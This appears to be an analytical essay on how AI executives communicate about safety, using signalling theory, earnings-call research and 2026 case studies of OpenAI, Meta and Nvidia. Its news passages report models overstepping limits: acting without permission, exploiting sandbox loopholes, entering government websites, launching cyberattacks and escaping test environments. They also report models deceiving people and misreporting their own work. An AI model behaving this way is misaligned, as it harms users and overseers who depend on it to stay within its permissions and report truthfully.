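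Farrell and Rabin then change the example so that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would now get a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the other, so she would claim high ability too, and the claim carries no information. An executive's statement that a product is safe is uninformative for the same reason if the executive wants customers to believe it whether or not it is true.

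Most speakers share some interests with their listeners. An AI company wants sales, but a disaster caused by its model would hurt the company too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled communication between people with partly shared interests. In their model, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

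A simple version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through on a scale from 0 to 1, shows why. Suppose that a model's true safety θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and that only the executive knows it. Listeners form an estimate a and want it to be accurate. The executive wants it to be b points too high. Their losses are:

- for listeners, (θ − a)²
- for the executive, (θ + b − a)²

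If b is 10, listeners cannot take exact reports at face value, because an executive with a model at 50 would report 60. If they subtracted 10 from every report, the executive would add another 10. Two vague messages can work, however: "not very safe" below some cut-off c and "fairly safe" above it. Listeners then estimate the midpoint of the matching interval, which is c/2 or (c + 100)/2. An executive exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the messages, so the executive's preferred estimate, c + b, has to lie halfway between those midpoints:

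c + b = c/2 + 25, so c = 50 − 2b

When b is 10, the cut-off is 30. Listeners estimate 15 if told the model is below it and 65 if told it is above. An executive whose model is at 25 wants them to believe 35. Exaggerating would move their estimate to 65, which is further from 35 than 15 is, so the executive admits that the model is not very safe. When b reaches 25, the cut-off falls to zero and listeners learn nothing from what the executive says. When b is 5, three different messages are possible.

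On this account, some vagueness arises because the executive and the listeners have different interests, and asking the executive to be more sincere will not remove it. Listeners may still learn a little from a vague answer. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Comparisons may be more believable than general assurances. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants a sale whatever the truth but can still credibly tell a buyer which of two products is better. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An AI executive might be more believable about which of two models is safer than about whether either is safe. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference for selling one product over the other could determine what the seller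 says.

### What makes a statement costly

A statement is more informative if making it would hurt the company more when it is false than when it is true. Legal penalties can create this difference, as with sworn testimony or a prospectus. In one version of the theory, which Wolitzky also describes, lying hurts speakers more the further their statements are from the truth. Someone can measure that distance for "31 percent" but not for "extensive testing", so vague speakers largely avoid the harm.

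Actions can also be signals that are hard to fake. In the classic theory of signalling, which Farrell and Rabin trace to Michael Spence, an able worker might get more education than a less able worker would be willing to get. A company can send a similar signal by giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work, because that access would do more harm to a company with something to hide.

A promise can hurt a company later. If H4's successor exceeds the ten-point limit, Halden must give up sales or visibly break its word. Halden could also raise the limit shortly before the test, so a critic should compare a promise with earlier versions of the company's policy.

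### Silence as bad news

Executives can also say nothing. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and concluded that listeners should take silence as bad news. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with Crawford and Sobel's, in which speakers can say anything. The assumption that speakers cannot lie suits a test result that outsiders can verify.

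Suppose five firms have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Everyone knows the five scores, but only the firm itself knows which one it has. Publishing is free, and every firm wants listeners to think its score is as high as possible. The table starts with all five silent.

| Step | Scores of the silent firms | Score listeners assume | Firms that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
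| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | None |

The best firms publish their scores because listeners would otherwise assume they were average. That lowers the average of the firms still silent, so the next-best firm publishes too, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Listeners can then work out its score even if it stays silent.

The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. If publishing hurt a firm as much as losing 0.6 points, the firm with a score of 2 would stay silent, because it would gain only 0.5 by publishing. Listeners could then no longer tell that firm from the worst one. Some firms may not have run the test, in which case they have no score to hide. And if a company designs and marks its own test, outsiders may be unable to verify the result.

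Listeners also have to be sceptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to respond. Theory predicts that all players except those with the very worst information will disclose it, but in the game players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the responding players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly judged how the others would respond.

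In the five-firm example, if listeners assumed that every silent firm had a score of 2.5, the firms with scores of 1 and 2 would benefit from silence. Listeners would overrate those two firms by an average of one point until they saw the real scores. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI safety, because the results of unpublished tests seldom come out.

### Non-answers in earnings calls

Investors get regular feedback on executives' answers. Analysts question executives every quarter, and later results show what the executives left out. Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010) found in *Does Silence Speak?* that managers regularly left questions unanswered and that investors seemed "to interpret no news as bad news". The best predictors of unanswered questions included the company's size and performance, its risk of being sued and how far the chief executive's pay depended on the share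 price.

To study non-answers on a larger scale, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, had two people read each of 1,796 responses and mark any explicit non-answers, with research assistants settling disagreements. They then used 1,296 of the responses to write search patterns for phrases such as "we do not disclose these numbers", and tested them on the other 500.

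The patterns flagged 79 percent of the non-answers in the test sample, but only 59 percent of the responses they flagged were real non-answers. Overall, they classified 89 percent of responses correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have been right 86 percent of the time, because the published rates imply that the sample contained only 71 non-answers.

Across two million exchanges from 2002 to 2015, about 11 percent of questions got a non-answer, or between three and four in a typical call. Speakers refused to answer in 8.2 percent of responses, said they were unable to answer in 3.6 percent, and offered to talk after the call in 0.2 percent (one response can contain more than one kind of non-answer).

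These figures leave out most dodging and deflection. Gow and colleagues give the example of Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, who was asked about the company's higher software prices in Australia and kept talking about the importance of another product, Creative Cloud. Their patterns cannot detect this because Narayen never said he wouldn't answer. The 11 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often executives evade questions, and it is not comparable with the reply rates for politicians.

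The circumstances in which executives refuse to answer are more useful for judging AI companies. Gow and colleagues found that companies were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to leave questions about products unanswered, and that this difference was larger where competition was more intense. Companies were generally more forthcoming before raising money, but they were less willing to answer questions about future performance shortly before selling shares or bonds, when their legal liability was higher.

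The published version, *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (Gow and colleagues, 2021), adds that questions were more likely to draw non-answers when they had a negative tone or asked for more detail. Questions about performance also tended to go unanswered, but less so when the news was good. This fits the disclosure argument, since companies with good results have more reason to share them.

Later research supports the finding that investors dislike non-answers. Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls*, which covers 1.2 million answers, reports that share prices fell shortly after executives dodged questions or gave muddled replies. This reaction from investors does not prove that the executives were hiding bad news.

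Specialists may also struggle to interpret non-answers. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, used language models to find non-answers in 107,564 exchanges between analysts and managers of large American companies from 2019 to 2024. Calls with more non-answers were associated with larger forecast errors and more disagreement among analysts. Liang and Carrasco Kind think this is because managers withhold answers for many different reasons, which leaves analysts confused. If non-answers were simply bad news, analysts could lower their forecasts and become more accurate.

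Listeners can learn to spot evasion without distrusting everyone. In experiments reported in *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls*, Barcellos (2025) used simple prompts to encourage investors to suspend judgement, look for evidence on both sides and consider other plausible explanations. These investors were better at spotting dodges and non-answers, and they did not mark down adequate replies.

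### What a transcript can't show

Software that judges answers can mistake cautious wording for evasion. Ma and colleagues sorted earnings-call answers into direct, intermediate and fully evasive, after annotators agreed too little on a five-level scale. Even with three levels, 10 of the 11 disagreements in a sample of 100 answers involved the intermediate one. About half of their software's errors were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, often because of a hedge such as "we do expect". A critic can make the same mistake. "We think the gap is about four points, though the sample was small" is more substantive than a confident "H4 is safe", despite the hedging.

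An answer can also read well in a transcript and come from a company in trouble. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) had a language model apply a 45-item checklist to 1,039 earnings calls, 212 of which came before a notice that the company would file its accounts late. The items included whether the manager gave a number, a timeline or a clear yes or no. They measured how often a system gave a higher risk score to a call that preceded a late filing than to one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The checklist scored 0.55, while a system that analysed the sound of the conversation scored 0.90 in the main run and averaged 0.85 over three runs.

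Late filing is a poor measure of evasiveness, since a company can miss a deadline for many reasons. The audio might also have reflected differences between companies, such as the quality of their phone lines. Call length alone scored 0.71. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a well-formed answer as evidence that all is well. The checklist covered only the words of the exchange, so it could not show whether they matched the company's documents or earlier statements.

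### When "we do not know" is a substantive answer

One objection to the five checks is that honest answers can fail them. An executive who says "we do not know" gives no test, date or result, and Gow and colleagues count the phrase as a non-answer. Under the clarity taxonomy it is a clear non-reply rather than an evasion, but it may still lack substance.

An admission of uncertainty should count as substantive if the executive says exactly what the company does not know, what it has done to find out and when it expects an answer. Halden's chief executive might say: "We don't know yet whether H4 could help a novice grow pathogens. It has passed our written tests, but we haven't run the exercise with volunteers. We'll publish the results by 30 June, and until then H4 will refuse questions about growing pathogens." An outsider could show that this was false if records showed that Halden had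 already run the exercise, if June ended without results, or if H4 answered such questions before then. "Nobody really knows where this technology is going" gives an outsider nothing to check, and it leaves out whether the company has tried to find out.

For some questions, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is before 2035, nobody can promise an answer by a set date. An executive can still give a wide range of probabilities, explain the reasons for it and say what evidence would change it. No single event could prove the range wrong, but a critic can compare it with what the executive tells investors or said the year before.

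Liang and Carrasco Kind offer some support for treating ignorance differently from refusal. Of the five kinds of non-answer they studied, which included claims to lack information, only direct refusals were associated with worse forecasts. This is weak evidence that claims to lack information are harmless, because Gow and colleagues found claims of inability less than half as common as refusals, and a real effect is harder to detect with fewer cases.

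Leaders can also avoid suspicion by saying "We do not know," because listeners take silence as a sign of bad news only if they are confident that the company has the information. A company might even skip a test so that its leaders can truthfully say they don't know the result. A reporter who hears this answer can ask whether the company ran the test and, if not, why.

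## OpenAI's developer conference, September 2026

DevDay is OpenAI's annual conference for programmers who build products on its models. In 2026 it took place in San Francisco on 29 September, the day after OpenAI announced that it was withholding a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Altman did not mention the model in his keynote, but he had discussed it on television beforehand, and he took reporters' questions about safety afterward. The Associated Press at first reported that he had avoided any reference to security concerns, then corrected its story the same day.

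### The withheld model

GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI had planned to release the update in October. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" that people might eventually see as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

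News of the GPT-6.1 delay came out on 28 September, when Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes the Journal's summary of Jain's remarks, which said that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

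Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model was better than the one on sale in other ways: it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and gave up less easily. OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model but gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

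OpenAI had other safety problems that week. Digital Trends reports that the company had recently halted training of its most powerful models, after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI described this as a separate case. On 28 September it also apologised to Australia, where its models had entered government websites without authorisation, and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports the apology and a study that the UK's AI Security Institute published that day. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models.

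### The day of the keynote

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, Altman spoke to Kate Rooney of CNBC before he went on stage. He told her that the withheld model was a little worse on a few of OpenAI's evaluations, and he put the decision to withhold it in the "abundance of caution category".

He then gave his keynote to 2,500 developers. He introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, along with a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol and a $500 subscription. He announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an AI research intern, and closed by saying he hoped the future would be more like a Renaissance than an industrial revolution. Reporters questioned him afterwards.

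The AP published two versions of its story about the day. The first (Associated Press, 2026) doesn't mention the question session. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) is the second version and ends with a note explaining the correction.

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Altman "avoided any reference to security concerns" around OpenAI's most advanced models | OpenAI had halted the rollout of a more advanced model the day before |
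| Keynote | Altman "did not address the scrapped model" | Altman "avoided making references to concerns around the shelved model" |
| Question session | No mention | Altman said OpenAI was investing more in safety, security and monitoring of agents |

The first version may have been accurate when the AP published it. CityNews posted its copy at 2:53 pm in Toronto (11:53 am in San Francisco) and last updated it at 6:47 pm. Constantin's report on the keynote had appeared only about 15 minutes before that first posting. The AP's reporter may well have filed before Altman had finished, or even started, answering questions. A keynote is the easiest part of such an event to report quickly because the company streams it live.

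The AP wrote in its correction that Altman "discussed security concerns" in the question session, but this does not establish that he discussed GPT-6.1 Astra there. He had discussed that model with CNBC, but neither version of the story mentions the interview. The corrected version still uses "avoided", which implies a motive, where "did not mention" would have described the keynote without implying one.

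Other outlets spread both versions. Gulf News' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves another model* reprinted the first, so its readers learned only that Altman had avoided the subject. AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reprinted the corrected text without the note. Anyone accusing Altman of evasion, or defending him, should check which version they have read.

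### Altman's answers that day

News reports give Altman's answers to CNBC and to reporters but mostly leave out the exact questions. The labels below are therefore provisional, based on the assumption that each questioner asked directly about the subject of the answer. The table also shows the results of the three checks that depend only on a speaker's words.

| Answer | Label | Specific? | Could an outsider find it false? | Trigger and consequence? |
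|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld the model because it was a little worse on a few evaluations | Explicit | Names the model but no test or score | Only with the scores, and "a little" could cover many results | Does not say what result would allow a release |
| Pacing means pushing safety and alignment ahead of capabilities | Explicit | Gives no way to measure either | No | Neither |
| OpenAI will not list its shares until it can make confident safety claims | General | Gives no date | Hardly, because OpenAI judges its own confidence | Has both, but outsiders cannot observe the trigger |
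| Altman knows of no other incident as serious as the Hugging Face breach | Partial | Names one incident for comparison | Yes, if records showed that he knew of one | Not a promise |
| OpenAI is investing more in safety, security and monitoring | General | Gives no amount | Only with internal spending or staffing records | Neither |

A critic could dispute some of these labels. The answer about investment would be explicit if a reporter had asked only whether OpenAI was spending more, but a deflection if they had asked what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

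Altman could have given more detail about the investment. In November, Brockman said that OpenAI had moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap. That answer is specific enough for a former employee to contradict. If Brockman is right, the move had already happened when Altman spoke to reporters in September.

### Pacing

Altman told reporters that pacing "means that we push safety and alignment ahead of capabilities", according to Raj, who cites The Verge. He had told CNBC that it did not mean OpenAI wanted to stop building better models, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Altman clearly explained what he meant by the word. His replies don't show how anyone could tell whether safety was ahead, since nobody has a common scale for comparing a model's alignment with its ability to write code.

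Altman's definition also omitted outside confirmation, which Amodei's essay had included as part of pacing. But Altman had promised on 12 September to give evaluators the access Amodei proposed.

The looser definition also let Altman support pacing while opposing a slowdown. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that by 5 October he was arguing against Anthropic's call for slower development and saying that AI's benefits justified accepting some risk of misuse, scams and hacks. The two positions are consistent if pacing does not require a company to slow down. A listener who took "pacing" in its ordinary sense could easily have thought that Altman had promised more than he had.

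OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra does give the definition some content. The model was better at many tasks but worse on alignment. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had followed the same process before, and Axios reports that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra for safety testing.

Withholding a model is also more informative than a statement, because it costs the company sales. How much OpenAI lost is unclear, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. A spokesperson also said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

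### Safety claims and the share listing

Altman argued that the listing mattered for safety because investors might press a public company to put their expectations first. He did not want OpenAI to "barrel, all guns blazing, towards an IPO" (an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public), but he also thought that waiting too long would be bad for the world.

Altman's condition for listing, that OpenAI be able to make "confident safety claims", has the same weakness as the fictional Halden's promise never to release a model it wasn't confident in, because the company itself decides when it is confident. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) relays a slightly different version from the Financial Times in *올트먼 "AI 안전 확신 들 때까지 오픈AI IPO 추진 안해"*. There, Altman wanted OpenAI to reach the next stage of AI without people arguing over the percentage chance that it would do something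 bad to the world. Outsiders could at least observe whether that argument had ended, but it might end because people lost interest rather than because the models had become safe.

Altman had given a more testable answer earlier in the month. When Fortune asked him about a stock market listing, he said "I would say not 2026" and gave safety and alignment work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). An OpenAI listing before the end of December would have proved him wrong, and in mid-November the company was still ruling one out for the year.

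Altman has also kept giving the same reason. On 15 September, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. In October he told Vanity Fair that if putting the mission first made the share price drop, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

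OpenAI may also have reasons other than safety for delaying a listing. Raj reports that it was trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise so much privately gives up less by waiting, though its private investors may also pressure it. Staying private also spares OpenAI the legal risks of a prospectus.

### Three descriptions of the same model

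Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also explained the decision. In October he told a committee of British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

| Speaker | What was wrong with the model | How serious it was |
|---|---|---|
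| Jain, 28 September | Exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work | It "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Altman, 29 September | Scored lower on a few evaluations | A little worse, with no big, frightening risk |
| Duff Gordon, October | Refused too little | It had not progressed enough |

Altman and Jain agree that the model was worse than its predecessor. Jain also named the faults, and they matter more to a user than "a little worse" suggests. Someone who gives an agent access to their email needs it to stay within its permissions and report truthfully what it did. A small drop in the average score could hide a serious failure of that kind, or it could be the minor setback on a few tests that Altman described. Only the scores could show which. OpenAI usually publishes them in a system card when it releases a model, but it withheld this one.

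"Abundance of caution" is also hard to reconcile with "didn't quite meet the bar". A company acts out of an abundance of caution when it does more than its own rules require, but withholding a model that fails those rules is just following them. Both descriptions can be true only if OpenAI sets its bar so high that a model can miss it and still be fairly safe. Jain called the bar "extremely high" but did not say what score a model needed to pass.

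Duff Gordon's description differs more. A model that has not progressed enough may still have improved, whereas Jain and Altman both described one that had got worse. Most people would probably take "didn't refuse enough" to mean that the model agreed to too many harmful requests, a fault that neither Jain nor Altman had mentioned, though it could loosely mean that the model should have declined to exceed its authorisation. Duff Gordon was speaking to lawmakers without a script, so he may have simplified a technical result, but an MP who relied on his answer would have understood the problem differently from someone who had read Jain's interview.

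All these comparisons also depend on how safe GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI had called it "our most aligned model yet" and reported that it produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of computer use. But in the AI Security Institute's study, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyberattacks. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. Still, "a little worse" than GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring if GPT-6 Astra had got worse in an important respect.

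### From "very confident" to "confident safety claims"

In mid-September, Altman told a San Francisco conference he was "very confident" OpenAI and the industry could develop AI safely, The Irish Times reported. Two weeks later, he told reporters that OpenAI needed to be able to make confident safety claims, which implies that it could not yet make them for the models it expected to build next.

These statements are consistent, because the first is a forecast of what the company will achieve and the second is about the evidence it can show. An engineer may be confident of building a safe bridge before finishing the calculations an inspector would need.

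The basis for the forecast is less clear. On the morning of DevDay, Altman disagreed with Jensen Huang's description of AI safety as an engineering problem. According to Reporter.gr, Altman told CNBC that it was also a scientific problem, because researchers did not yet fully understand how to align models with human goals and values. That leaves room for optimism, but "very confident" is a strong phrase to use about an unsolved scientific problem.

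"Very confident" also leaves open how large the remaining risk is. Mynet's *OpenAI CEO'su açıkladı* reports that Altman said in the Fortune interview that it would be unacceptable to run a risk of about 10 percent that everyone would die by the end of the decade. He did not say how high he thought the risk was or what level he would accept.

Each statement also suited its occasion. In mid-September, while politicians and companies were debating regulation, Altman was arguing that AI companies should be able to improve their models safely on their own, and sounding confident helped his argument. At DevDay he was explaining a withheld model and a delayed listing, so caution was more useful. He may also have become less confident, because by then OpenAI had halted training of its most powerful models and found that an update had made alignment worse. Changing his mind for those reasons would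 be to his credit, but neither Raj nor Constantin reports that he said he had.

### Other incidents

Altman's answer to CNBC about other incidents covered only those as serious as the Hugging Face breach. If CNBC's Rooney asked whether there had been any other incidents, the answer was incomplete. It probably misled few people who had followed the news, because OpenAI had already notified dozens of third parties.

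The answer also depends on what counts as serious. Shlegeris was probably more worried by the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. 최 reports that OpenAI had acknowledged taking weeks or months to detect such behaviour in its internal systems, so not knowing of another serious incident is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

In the same interview, Altman said OpenAI was trying to be as transparent as possible. The company had apologised to Australia the day before for keeping government agencies waiting, so his claim at best described what OpenAI now intended to do.

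A week later Politico asked Altman directly whether OpenAI's models had gone rogue in other, undisclosed cases. "We are in the process of disclosing more incidents," he replied, though he said he was aware of nothing else as severe. He explained the delay by saying that some incidents involved security flaws, so OpenAI gave the affected organisations time to fix them and often left it to them to go public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

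This is an implicit reply. Altman never said "yes", but his meaning is plain and consistent with what he told CNBC. His reason is good, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But he could still have said how many incidents remained or when OpenAI expected to finish disclosing them. Without a number or a date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise. And if the affected organisations decide what to publish, some incidents may never become public.

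Altman's other answers in the interview cover most of the taxonomy:

- On the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, he gave no specifics. He said that OpenAI ran alignment tests and expected each new model to be more reliable, and that he wanted to be able to trust the model that had access to his own email and texts. This is a general reply.
- On whether OpenAI could be liable for the Hugging Face hack, he said he did not know enough about the law. This is a claim of ignorance, although he went on to say that companies offering such models would need a liability framework.
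- On three safety researchers who had reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator, he declined to comment.

Altman clearly did not answer the last two questions, but a chief executive whose company faces lawsuits and is losing staff has ordinary reasons not to. His response to the first is harder to excuse, because Jain had described the model's faults to a newspaper eight days earlier and Altman could have repeated that description without revealing anything new.

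### The California lawsuit

Lawsuits against OpenAI may explain some of Altman's caution, because anything he said about the incidents could have become evidence. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June. On the day of DevDay, a nonprofit legal group also sued it in California and demanded better testing, monitoring and training of its models, according to 최.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a third suit, which centres on the Hugging Face breach and alleges that OpenAI did not adequately contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask for internal documents and question executives under oath, which no reporter at DevDay could do. They may want to know when staff first saw models escape their test environment, and what Altman knew when he told CNBC he was aware of no other incident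 as serious.

OpenAI announced on the same day that it was bringing in outside researchers, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate the safety of its models. TheWrap reports both events, but not whether one prompted the other. The announcement came nine weeks after Altman promised evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic was offering. It is more substantive than the promise because it names organisations that could say publicly if OpenAI did not let them in. Whether it fulfils the promise depends on the terms of access. The terms for METR's summer investigation were much tighter than those Amodei proposed.

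Altman and Brockman appeared at The New York Times' DealBook Summit two days after Bonta filed the suit. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He called for shared safety standards and more transparency between competitors, and said it would be very bad if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. Saying he didn't know was a clear non-reply, but it was fairly informative because it implied that the leaders of the two companies could not vouch for each other's safety work. It fits poorly with his September statement that he was very confident in the whole industry's ability to develop AI safely.

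### Was the event evasive?

The best argument for calling DevDay evasive concerns Dots, the agents that Altman introduced there. They run on GPT-6 Astra and work without constant supervision. OpenAI had just withheld Astra's successor, partly because that model carried on with tasks without permission. Developers deciding whether to let an agent run unattended had good reason to want to know this, but the keynote, the part of the event that most of them were likely to watch, didn't mention it. This was a significant omission, though not an evasion, because nobody had asked a question.

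A critic could add that Altman consistently chose mild words. "A little worse" and "abundance of caution" make the decision sound optional, whereas Jain had described a model that misreported its own work. A viewer who saw only the CNBC interview would have learned that OpenAI had withheld a model, but little about why that mattered.

However, OpenAI had announced the decision itself, and a named official had explained the faults on the record the day before DevDay. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's article to prepare people for the model's absence from the conference. That may have been good public relations, but a company trying to hide a safety problem would be unlikely to give the story to a national newspaper just before its biggest event. OpenAI (2026) also added an appendix about dots to GPT-6 Astra's system card on the day it launched them. Altman then took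 questions about safety in two settings, and none of the reports describes him refusing to answer or changing the subject.

The evidence does not support calling the event as a whole evasive. The AP came close to doing so in the first version of its story because it treated the keynote as the entire appearance. A better criticism is that most of Altman's answers contained too little to check. He told CNBC why OpenAI had withheld the model, but not which evaluations the model had done worse on, by how much, or what score would have let OpenAI release it.

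## Meta and Nvidia: disputing the question, September 2026

Altman agreed that safety should set the pace of AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia instead disputed the premises of the questions people were asking that month. Zuckerberg denied that AI companies needed to slow down together, and Huang denied that speed and safety conflict. Rejecting a question's premise can be a good answer when the premise is wrong, but it can also be a way to avoid answering.

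### Zuckerberg's keynote

On 23 September 2026, Zuckerberg opened his keynote at Meta Connect, the company's annual product conference, by raising the safety debate himself. AsiaOne's *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry had "a wide range of views" about the future, but that at Meta "we are optimists because we believe in people". He said the path to a safe future was to distribute the technology widely and create the right checks and balances, not to concentrate it in a few hands. Swissinfo's *Zuckerberg defiende «empoderar a las personas» con la IA* (2026) reports that he found it surprising that this view had become controversial.

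The safeguards he then described mostly protected users' data. Two weeks earlier, Meta had launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited the private virtual computer on which each user's Muse runs, and said Meta would soon offer a version that even Meta could not see into. He also mentioned the recording light on Meta's camera glasses.

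He does not discuss Meta's own hacking incident in any of these reports. On 6 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability during a test, after the outside testing company Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. A spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

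This omission, like the one in Altman's keynote, was not an evasion. Zuckerberg had also taken questions in an interview with the technology journalist Joanna Stern, who released it as the keynote ended. Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, wrote that they had talked about "whether AI is going to kill us all".

### The distribution argument

Zuckerberg set out the full argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. It runs roughly as follows:

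1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone.
2. Whoever controlled the only superintelligence would have power that nobody else could check.
3. If everybody has one, people check each other. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case, but courts would be fairer if both sides had one.
4. Each person's agent should therefore share that person's goals, within legal and safety limits, and not the company's.
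5. People won't trust an agent that acts against them. If billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, companies must have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals.
6. The agents then keep each other in check, and this balance of power keeps people safe.

The danger of concentrated power is real, but this argument is much more useful for deciding who should control powerful AI than for judging whether anyone can.

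The third step works best when both sides need about the same resources. In hacking, an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and that more people can find flaws in widely used open software. He is less certain about biological weapons, writing that there are few precedents and that Meta should adjust if "harmful examples emerge". That could be too late if the first example causes harm on a large scale.

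The fifth step treats popularity as evidence of safety. JawaPos' *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026) reports that Muse became the most popular free app in Apple's and Google's stores within weeks, but that is too little time for users to learn much about its rare failures. Suppose a billion agents each take ten actions a day, and one action in ten million goes badly wrong. There would be 1,000 serious failures a day, but a user with one agent would wait about 2,700 years, on average, to see one.

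Billions of agents running on the same model may also share the same fault, and then they can't check each other. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this by saying that several companies should build models with different values.

Distributing access to AI also differs from distributing control of it. Muse users can direct their own agents, but Meta trains the model and runs the computers. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Lane and reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, on the day of the essay. Glimmer fits the argument for distributing AI better than Muse does.

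Chan and Ortutay also quote Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Zuckerberg addresses this question in his essay. He wants most computing power to serve people's own goals, so that a self-improving AI system cannot overpower everyone else. He also says companies should watch such systems closely and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour. The essay does not define harmful behaviour or specify the adjustment. According to JawaPos, Zuckerberg said in the Stern interview that he saw no need for industry-wide coordination. He can hold both views if he thinks no system has yet shown signs of harmful behaviour, but then it matters a great deal what he would count as a sign.

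### When an agent acts against its user

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, has experienced a failure of this kind. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that she had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox, and that she called the incident a "rookie mistake". The agent was OpenClaw, which is not a Meta product.

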